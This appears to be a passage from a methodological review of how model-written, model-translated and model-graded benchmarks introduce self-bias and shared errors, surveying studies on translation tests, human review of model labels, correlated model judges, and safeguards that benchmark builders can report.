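*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) applied this calculation to an earlier experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by those same models. The models generally preferred model-written text, but their extra preference for their own was only 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The experiment measured preference rather than test performance, but the result suggests a limit of the design. If all models find model-written items easier, only a comparison with human-written items can reveal it.

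### Translation tests that models wrote and graded

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used the crossed design with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote the text graded the translations. The table shows each translator's average rank, where 1 is best.

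| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Claude, GPT and Gemini each came first on their own benchmark, and Claude came last on the other two. Xu and colleagues measured self-bias as the gap between a model's rank on its own benchmark and its average rank on the other two. The gap was 0.55 of a place for Claude, 0.29 for GPT and 0.26 for Gemini. Part of each gap may arise because the other two models also favoured themselves.

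To isolate the effect of writing the test, the team replaced the models' grades with scores from an independent translation metric. The advantage fell to 0.24 of a place for GPT, 0.12 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude. When the models only graded translations of human-written texts, they favoured their own by 0.30 to 0.44 of a place.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. In their results, writing and grading together produced more bias than writing alone. But for Gemini and GPT, grading human-written texts produced more bias than writing and grading together, so grading may account for most of the effect. This comparison is rough because the texts differed. For a benchmark with a fixed answer key, the smaller figures for writing alone are more relevant.

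The effect was larger when the models wrote in a language they handle poorly. From Bemba to English, the combined self-bias was 0.59 for Gemini, 0.20 for GPT and 0.62 for Claude. From English to Bemba, it was 0.15 for Gemini, while the other two ranked themselves slightly lower than their peers did. Reversing the direction also changes the language of the translations the models grade, so the source language may not explain the whole difference.

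A second task, in which the models wrote and answered chatbot questions, avoids that problem. Gemini's self-bias rose from 0.02 in English to 0.39 in Bemba, and Claude's from roughly zero to 0.18. GPT's was about 0.2 in both languages.

### Why varied instructions produced repetitive texts

Xu and colleagues suggest that self-bias comes from repetitive wording specific to each model. Although their prompts assigned each text a topic, length and style, each model's Bemba and Aymara texts resembled its own texts on other topics more than they resembled the other models' texts. A prompt that sets the topic and style can't supply words the model doesn't know, so a model with limited Bemba reuses the same few patterns. The difference in resemblance largely disappeared in English, where the models had plenty of words to choose from.

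About 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT's contained at least ten repeated four-word sequences, while none of Claude's did. In an Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini wrote the word *lurawinak* dozens of times in a row, then translated the passage as a normal sentence ending in "various other activities".

Xu and colleagues argue that a model repairs its own garbled text better than its competitors do. The effect looks small, since their percentages imply that Gemini left the repetition in 47 of its 52 garbled Aymara texts, and the other models each left it in 49 of them. Better evidence is that, for all three models, the advantage from writing the test was smaller on their most varied texts than on their most repetitive ones.

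### Wrong answers matter more than style

A model can also gain points from its own mistakes when it takes a test whose answer key it wrote. For example, it may wrongly state in the key that a tenant must leave when a lease expires, then repeat the error on the test and receive a point.

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with seven models that wrote tests modelled on two human-written benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro. They divided each model's score by the average score of a reference group, then compared this ratio on the model's own test with the ratio on the human-written one. A rise of 0.10 means a model with an average score on the human-written test would score 10% above average on its own. They then measured how much the ratio rose when the model supplied only one part of the test.

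| What the model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Answers to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Question content, with wording and answers by o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| New wording for human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The separate effects overlap, so they add up to more than the total. In the third row, OpenAI's o3-mini stands in for human writers and may have its own biases.

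The last row most closely matches benchmark preprocessing. If the reference models averaged 70%, the advantage from rewording would be about 1.4 percentage points in mathematics and 0.4 in language understanding. Yuan and colleagues give no margin of error for these small effects.

Other benchmarks also suggest that an independent answer key helps. *SemVerBench* (2026), a test of rules for software versions, computed its answers with two programs and found no significant advantage for any model on items written by its own family. But GPT-4.1 scored ten points higher on its family's 60 items, and a moderate bias could easily go undetected in a sample that small. *DevBench* (2026), a programming test written by three models, found only a small, non-significant advantage after allowing for each tested model's ability and other factors.

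Results varied by model family on *OenoBench* (2026), a test of wine knowledge. Anthropic's models scored 9 to 10 points higher on questions from their own family, while Google's scored 6 to 10 points lower on theirs. Google's questions were harder for every model, so the lower scores may reflect difficulty, as in Cedar's case. Anthropic's questions were easier only for Anthropic's models, which is better evidence of self-bias. *BenchBench* (2026) warns that differences in difficulty may also affect its own comparisons.

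The reverse mistake is to attribute a model's higher score to self-bias when the model is more capable. On *MultivationBench* (2026), models from the families that helped build the test scored 5.9 points higher overall than other models. Their lead was no larger on the model-written tasks, so they were probably just stronger.

An average near zero can also hide large effects for individual models. On *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that use tools, models scored an average of half a point higher on their own family's tasks. But one model, glm-5.1, scored 71.9% on its own family's tasks and 46.4% on the rest. It ranked second overall with 50.3%, but its score on the other families' tasks was level with the third-placed model's.

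A model that both writes questions and votes in a panel filter may gain from self-bias but lose from the own-vote penalty.

### Valid questions that are too easy

For *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two reading tests. CondaQA tests negation, for example by asking whether a man could still use his guitar after a fire that destroyed nearly everything except the guitar and a car. DROP tests reasoning about quantities. After the team revised its prompts several times, one author judged 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions valid. In a separate comparison, language researchers rated the model's questions valid slightly more often than the human-written originals.

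The team then gave five models the original questions and the valid model-written ones.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, model-written | DROP, human | DROP, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

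On DROP, every model gained 17 to 24 points and their ranking stayed the same. On CondaQA, GPT-4o went from last place to first, while Llama gained almost nothing and fell from first to third. GPT-4-Turbo gained only three points on the questions it had written, so self-bias is an unlikely explanation. Judging by the percentages, each version has only about 120 questions, so some of the reordering may be chance.

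Gill and colleagues suggest that the model's questions lack the creativity of human ones. The way the tests were prepared may also have contributed. The original DROP writers had to produce questions that an earlier reading model could not answer, but the team did not require this of GPT-4-Turbo. The team also dropped model-written questions when too few human annotators agreed on the answer, which may have removed some of the harder ones.

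### Search-engine tests

A test collection for search engines consists of queries and labels that record how relevant each passage is to each query. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) examined a collection with 51 queries written by people, 18 by GPT-4 and 13 by T5, an older language model. Search systems generally scored higher on the model-written queries, and systems built on GPT models appeared to benefit most.

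GPT-4 also rated relevance more generously than people did. Its labels raised one standard score, which runs from 0 to 1, by about 0.21. The extra benefit for GPT-based systems was much smaller, at 0.03 on another measure, and was not significant on the first.

Rahmani and colleagues conclude that synthetic data distorts absolute scores more than it distorts comparisons between systems. They use a statistical model to test whether GPT-4's labels favour GPT-based systems, but not whether its queries do. The evidence for a bias in the queries therefore comes from plots based on very few queries.

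### Why rankings agree in some studies and not in others

Several studies have compared rankings on synthetic and human tests. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had 13 models write questions about documents that already had human-written questions. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested systems that search documents and have a language model answer from the results. *AgentSearchBench* (2026) and *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared search methods on synthetic and more realistic queries.

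| Study | What it ranked | Agreement between synthetic and human tests |
|---|---|---|
| Majurski and Matuszek | Language models | Rank correlation of 0.91 for pooled multiple-choice questions, 0.25 to 0.92 for single writers |
| Van Elburg and colleagues | Four search settings | Mostly moderate to high |
| Van Elburg and colleagues | Five language models | Often low, sometimes inverted |
| Gill and colleagues, DROP | Five language models | Same order |
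| Gill and colleagues, CondaQA | Five language models | Four of ten pairs kept their order |
| *AgentSearchBench* | Types of search method | Broadly the same order |
| *Beyond Benchmark Scores* | Three search configurations | The synthetic leader had no lead on real queries |

The task explains some of the contrast. In van Elburg and colleagues' study, retrieving more passages usually improved results, whether a person or a model had written the questions. Language models differ in how they phrase answers, so a change in question style can affect them differently. GPT-4o wrote the synthetic questions, which were usually more specific than those of real users, and it was also one of the models tested. With so few systems, though, two systems swapping ranks changes the correlation considerably.

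A search method's performance can also depend on how queries are worded. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, the leading configuration, which combined keyword matching with matching by meaning, did well on long synthetic queries full of exact keywords. On real queries, it found a relevant result in the top five 53% of the time, compared with 55% for matching by meaning alone.

The results depended on which model wrote the questions, even when the method stayed the same. In Majurski and Matuszek's study, the correlation was 0.25 for questions written by the small Llama-3.2-3B and 0.92 for those written by Llama-4-Maverick. GPT-4.1-mini wrote such long, detailed questions that most models scored close to 100%, which made them hard to rank.

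Grading helps to explain the extreme result in the translation study, where each writing model also graded its close competitors. When the same three models wrote and graded tests for much weaker open models, they all ranked those models in the same order. In Majurski and Matuszek's study, where the documents supplied the answers and a separate model graded the open-ended replies, the writing models had no advantage on their own questions.

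### What could survive light rewording

If a model only rewords human-written items and people supply the answers, its wrong answers cannot be marked correct because of its own errors in the key, and it cannot select subjects that favour it. Those advantages can return if the model also filters the source data or writes the answer key, as GPT-4o did when it labelled Jung and colleagues' moral dilemmas.

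An advantage from style could remain, though Yuan and colleagues' estimates suggest that it is small in English. Majurski and Matuszek also had to reword most of their human-written questions so that they made sense without the documents. The choice of rewording model made little difference to the ranking, as the correlation between the human and pooled synthetic multiple-choice tests was between 0.94 and 0.98 with each of the three models they tried. They checked automatically for undue changes to the questions, but did not report whether models scored differently on the reworded questions than on the originals.

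Rewording can also make questions easier by adding detail. In one case, "What day was the game played on?" became a question that named Super Bowl 50, the stadium and the city. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) found that search queries written entirely by a model were too detailed and formal, while experts judged queries based on human examples to be about as realistic as human ones.

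The repetitive wording that Xu and colleagues found may also appear in model-translated items, even though their subject matter comes from a human source. A model that translates English items into Bemba is still limited by its ability to write Bemba. The results may therefore apply more to benchmarks translated into languages in which the model is weak than to English paraphrases.

A crossed experiment could separate these possible causes of self-bias. Several models would each reword the same human-written items and write new items on the same topics, while people would write all the answer keys. Every model would then answer the original items and all the reworded and new ones. If models did better than other models on items they had reworded themselves, that would show that wording alone can cause self-bias. If they had this advantage only on new items they had written, that would suggest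 the content is responsible. Repeating the experiment with model-written answer keys would measure the effect of shared mistakes, and running it in both English and Bemba would test the role of language ability.

Such a study should include many models. Żatuchin calculates that, with 200 choices for each pairing of a writer and a reader, five models give a 66% chance of detecting a five-point advantage and eight give 86%. With five models, reaching 85% would take 3,000 choices per pairing. The exact numbers would differ for test scores.

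## Trials of safeguards

Builders try to keep a preprocessing model's errors out of a benchmark by having people review its output, having other models check it, or improving the pipeline itself. Researchers have tested all three safeguards, though often on related tasks such as labelling texts and grading answers.

### People reviewing a model's suggestions

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how people label texts when they can see a model's suggestions. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 410 people online, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccines. Annotators could attach any of 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

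One group worked without help. Three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either in a plain list, in a list that named AI as the source, or as options already highlighted on the screen. The team repeated the plain-list version with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, and with GPT-4 on conversations from Boston.

| New York excerpts | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three people also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
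| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against people's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama's average F1 against people's labels | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Average seconds per excerpt | 54 | 66 to 91 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and wrongly added labels. The right-hand column gives each model's F1 against labels that people chose after seeing that model's suggestions. The models' answers were the same in both columns, so the whole rise in F1 came from the change in people's labels.

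The suggestions also changed how often annotators found different motives for vaccination in the conversations. Without suggestions, they found data mentioned as a motive a quarter as often as getting back to normal, but with GPT-4's plain list, they found the two equally often.

Naming AI as the source of the suggestions made little difference. Annotators failed the built-in comprehension questions about as often with suggestions as without, so they don't seem to have stopped reading. They also reported more confidence in their answers with suggestions, so a builder can't use reviewers' confidence as evidence that a check worked. The suggestions saved no time. Annotators who saw them spent extra seconds, possibly because they also had to rate the suggestions.

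The new labels may have been no worse, since people working alone overlook things. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset of sentences that reveal something about the speaker, reports that its first annotators found only about half of the examples for many labels. A model found some they had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish "doesn't look vegetarian". Some of the 15 extra excerpts in New York may really have been about data. But even if the labels improved, a model's score against an answer key it helped to write is poor evidence of its ability.

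GPT-4 and Llama also agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with unaided people. A benchmark builder who uses one model's suggestions may therefore raise the other model's score too. Schroeder and colleagues compared each model with labels made using its own suggestions, so their main results do not show how large this increase would be or whether it could change a ranking.

The experiment used crowdworkers, and experts might resist the model's labels more. It applies most directly to benchmarks in which people approve a model's labels on matters of judgement, but *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems on a task with right answers. In that study, 2,784 people checked carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion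 accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonus payments had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who favoured it.

A benchmark reviewer who must rewrite every summary they reject has a reason to accept doubtful ones, because rejecting them means more work. Benchmark builders could have one person flag faults and another fix them, though Beck and colleagues did not test this.

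Another precaution is to hide the model's answer until annotators have made their own judgements, as *WhoSaidIt* did. For *MIRROR* (2026), a test of whether models know their own limits, one author audited 420 items with the automated scores hidden and disagreed with 42 of the automated labels. In 40 of those cases, software had misread the response. Neither project compared hidden with visible answers, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Hiding the answer also removes most of the work that using a model would save, because people have to do the whole task themselves.

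Human checks remove many gross errors. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* compares two sets of Icelandic questions that models wrote from Wikipedia. People corrected one set, which still contained errors but far fewer than the other. The other set includes a question about a man whose name does not appear in the source article. Different models wrote the two sets, so the corrections may not account for the whole difference.

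*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), a study of how research papers document their datasets, rechecked 100 labels that had passed human quality control and judged 26% of them wrong. But the recheck used a model's output, so the same tendency to adopt suggestions could have inflated that figure.

### A slant that no single item reveals

Reviewers usually check whether each prepared item is faithful to its source. This can miss a slant even if every reviewer is careful.

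Suppose 100 of the tenants' posts describe a landlord's visit in words that a model could fairly summarise as either "went in without permission" or "came in unexpectedly". A reviewer would approve either version. If the model chooses the milder one 90 times, the benchmark understates intrusions even though no summary contains an error.

The pattern appears only when someone counts the wordings across the whole set and compares the total with a reference, such as human summaries. If human summarisers chose the mild wording half the time, 65 or more mild versions out of 100 would occur by chance less than once in 500 tries. A count can therefore detect a much weaker slant than the one in the example, while the item-by-item check would still find nothing.

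Schroeder and colleagues' results show the same problem in practice. At least three people approved the data label on each of the 19 excerpts, but only the total showed how far the labels had shifted.

Agreement between reviewers doesn't help either, because reviewers who see the same suggestion will agree more often, whether or not it is right. Beck and colleagues also cite earlier research in which annotators who corrected a machine's labels made more systematic errors than annotators who worked alone.

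### Models checking one another

A second model is a useful check only if it tends to err on different items from the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the wrong answers of 71 models on the MMLU questions in Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

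Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others, and if the answer key is mistaken, good models will agree on correct answers that are marked wrong.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even stronger link between forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), which builds in some correlation. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any prejudice. The 0.77 is therefore a poor guide to how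 often models would miss the same faulty test item.

Grading is closer to checking benchmark items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. A standard formula converts such a correlation, r, into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as n correlated ones:

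> effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With n = 3 and r = 0.56, the three models are worth about 1.4 independent votes. Adding more models can never raise this above 1/r, or about 1.8 votes at this correlation. The formula measures lost information and does not predict how often a majority will be right.

Suppose three models check translations for softened insults. Each misses 10% of the softened insults, and a translation passes if at least two models miss the problem. If the errors are independent, any given pair of models misses the same insult 1% of the time, and the vote lets through 2.8% of the softened insults. Shared errors can raise that rate.

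If half of each model's misses are on the same insults, perhaps because all three models learned the same polite usage, the vote lets through the 5% that every model misses, plus about 0.8% from the remaining, independent errors. The total of 5.8% is twice as high as before, although each model is just as accurate. Neither adding models that miss the same insults nor rejecting every translation that even one model flags would catch that 5%. The errors in this example correlate at about 0.47, less than Hossain and colleagues measured for their three leading models.

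Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a larger panel of nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right on 90.9% of the items where it was unanimous.

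On a second set of sentences, the best single model scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be defensible minority readings. A benchmark that relied on the panel would still be biased away from the majority view on those items.

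Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent, but it does not always make the majority vote more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Larger and more mixed panels also reduced the own-vote penalty in Li's experiments, but such panels do not remove errors that all the models share.

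A checker from another company is not necessarily independent of the rewriter. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team adjusted for those models' accuracy. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 model rated a small Qwen2.5 model above Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored ten points higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions. A checker might similarly approve a rewrite because the two models share habits.

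### What better pipelines fixed

Yukhymenko and colleagues tried to improve translation by having a model translate each item several times, then choose or combine the best parts. In their ranking method, the model compares the versions repeatedly, with each version appearing once in every position, and then corrects the winner. Five versions require 11 calls to the model. The team translated each question together with its answer options.

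The new Ukrainian translation also changes items whose grammar gives away the answer. One item asks whether the blanket or the bed escaped a wine stain, and in an earlier translation the verb's ending revealed that it was the bed. The new version prints all the possible endings in brackets, which hides the answer but is not how any Ukrainian would normally write.

Gemini-2.5-Flash compared the new Ukrainian translation of MMLU with the existing one in Global-MMLU, and rated the new one better on 62% of items and the old one better on 14%. Yukhymenko and colleagues chose Gemini because GPT models had done the translating, but the evidence that different models share errors weakens this precaution. Their other evidence is translation metrics and the scores of four mid-sized models, which rose by an average of 0.9 points on MMLU and 3.4 points on WinoGrande across the languages tested.

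Higher scores don't clearly indicate better quality, because closing a leak should lower scores. Gemma-3-12B, the largest of the four models, lost 3.9 points on the Ukrainian WinoGrande, while the others gained 2.3 to 5.5. Its lead over Qwen3-8B shrank from 7.3 points to 1.1. Perhaps Gemma had benefited more from the leaks. The benchmark has only 1,267 items, so chance could also explain part of the change.

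Two problems remained. When the model ranked five versions, the one it saw second had an average rank of 2.1, instead of the 3 expected without position bias. This does not necessarily bias the text, since all five versions came from the same translator, but position partly decided which version won. All four models also scored 0.7 to 3.5 points lower on the new Bulgarian WinoGrande than on an older one made with professional translators. Yukhymenko and colleagues conclude that some translations still need people.

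In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) automatically audited EU20, a set of five English benchmarks that the translation service DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. A structural check found 327 HellaSwag questions with empty answer options in at least one language. It also found that the worked examples shown to models before each HellaSwag question came from the test itself. The team calculated that this leak could raise a score by at most 0.08 points, so they did not rerun the tests.

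Three language models then marked translation errors, and an error counted if two of them marked the same kind. They judged 73% of the ARC items clean but only 19% of the HellaSwag items. The Icelandic readers had also found HellaSwag the worst of their translated tests, which gives the automatic result some support. The models classed most mistranslations as serious.

The audit's other tool, a metric that scores translations automatically, is harder to trust. It rated DeepL's MMLU above the human-edited Global-MMLU in all five languages compared. Thellmann and colleagues suggest that small differences in phrasing raised DeepL's scores. A benchmark builder who selected translations by such a metric might therefore favour a machine's style over a human editor's. The team recommends using automatic checks to decide where human reviewers should look first. It did not measure how the errors it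 found affect models' scores.

In *Silencer*, Yuan and colleagues measured self-bias in model-written tests and also tried to remove it. Several models pooled their lists of topics, reworded one another's questions, and corrected their answer keys using the other models' answers. The team then combined the tests, giving more weight to those that agreed with the combined result. Average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation with human-written benchmarks rose from 0.66 to 0.83. The process used about 30% more tokens.

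Most of the reduction came from combining the tests. In mathematics, the first three steps lowered self-bias only from 0.12 to 0.10, and plain mixing then lowered it to about 0.02. Much of this drop is dilution, because a model that wrote a third of the questions has an advantage on only that third of the test. With three writers, plain mixing left a self-bias of 0.03, about a third of 0.10.

Having models reword one another's questions, the step closest to preprocessing, had little effect on its own. It lowered self-bias from 0.121 to 0.107 in mathematics and from 0.080 to 0.076 in language understanding, but did not change it in common-sense reasoning. But the step targets the repetitive style that Xu and colleagues could not remove by instructing models to vary their texts.

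Combining tests cannot remove a bias that most of the writers share, and giving more weight to agreement may strengthen it. The answer keys also improved only slightly. Another model, o3-mini, judged 87.7% of the answers correct before the process and 89.2% after it. Chen and colleagues avoided part of this problem in RPC-Bench by limiting the models' roles and having people write most of the answers.

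### What builders could report

Documentation can let other researchers find bias, but it does not remove the bias. The options differ in what they reveal and what resources they require.

Naming the models that prepared the data is the easiest safeguard. If builders give the dated release and the full prompt, readers can see which tested models might benefit from self-bias or suffer from the own-vote penalty. This identifies a risk but doesn't measure it, and nobody can rerun the step once a company withdraws the model. Many papers are unclear even about basic facts, such as whether people or machines made the annotations. The annotators for *Datasheets Aren't Enough* often classified human-made annotations as machine-made.

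Keeping the discarded items lets other researchers check whether some kinds were removed more often than others, and score models on the removed items. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors that models planted in scientific papers, reports how many errors of each type survived each filter, and shows that the mix of types changed during filtering. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition of Humanity's Last Exam, publishes 689 items that its reviewers could neither confirm nor repair.

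Discarded forum posts cost little to store, but they may contain abuse or private details. A builder who can't release them could publish counts by topic, or have someone read a random sample. Finding no wrongly removed posts in a sample of 300 would suggest that fewer than about 1% of the discarded posts were wrongly removed.

Testing models on both the source and the prepared version is the most informative option, because it measures both the overall shift in scores and the shift for each model. *HLE-Verified* tested eight models this way. Their accuracy rose by an average of 7 to 10 points on the corrected edition, and by 30 to 40 points on the items that had contained errors.

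The comparison needs many questions. If rewording changes whether a model is right on a fifth of them, equally often in each direction, a 500-question test would measure that model's shift in score to within about four points. Measuring the difference between two models' shifts to within two points would take nearly 4,000 questions, if the models' changes were unrelated. Models may also have memorised the source text, in which case a drop in scores might mean that the rewording had stopped them from benefiting from it.

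A noise floor, measured by rewording the items, helps to interpret such a comparison, as it did for the Spanish bias scores in Kumar's experiment. It requires another round of rewording and testing for each version. The noise floor can also hide a bias. If the rewording model softens complaints every time, the softening becomes part of the noise floor, and a prepared version that softens them equally will look normal. Having people reword at least a sample of the items would guard against that.

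| Safeguard | Bias addressed | Tested effect | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review a model's labels | Wrong labels | People's overlap with GPT-4's labels rose from 40% to at least 81% (Schroeder and colleagues) | Reviewers adopt suggestions and can miss a slant across the set |
| People judge before seeing the model's answer | Reviewers' reliance on suggestions | No comparison with ordinary review | Size of the benefit; little labour saved |
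| Several models vote | One model's errors | Three leading models worth 1.4 votes (Hossain and colleagues) | Errors that the models share |
| A model ranks several translations | Mistranslation, mismatched grammar, answer leaks | Average scores up 0.9 to 3.4 points (Yukhymenko and colleagues) | Professional Bulgarian version still gave higher WinoGrande scores |
| Automatic translation audit | Missing text and mistranslation | 19% to 73% of items judged clean, depending on the benchmark (Thellmann and colleagues) | Effect on model scores; cultural fit |
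| Several models write and correct a test | Self-bias | Fell from 0.113 to 0.009 (Yuan and colleagues) | Slants that most of the writers share |
| Naming models and prompts | Self-bias, own-vote penalty | None measured | Shows a risk but not its size |
| Keeping discarded items | Unequal removal | Revealed a changed mix of error types (*FLAWS*) | Privacy and harmful content |
| Testing on both versions | Level shift and model-specific shifts | Revealed a rise of 7 to 10 points after corrections (*HLE-Verified*) | Memorised sources; many items needed |
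| Reporting a noise floor | Ordinary rewording effects mistaken for bias | Accounted for the Spanish drop (Kumar) | Slant in the rewordings themselves |
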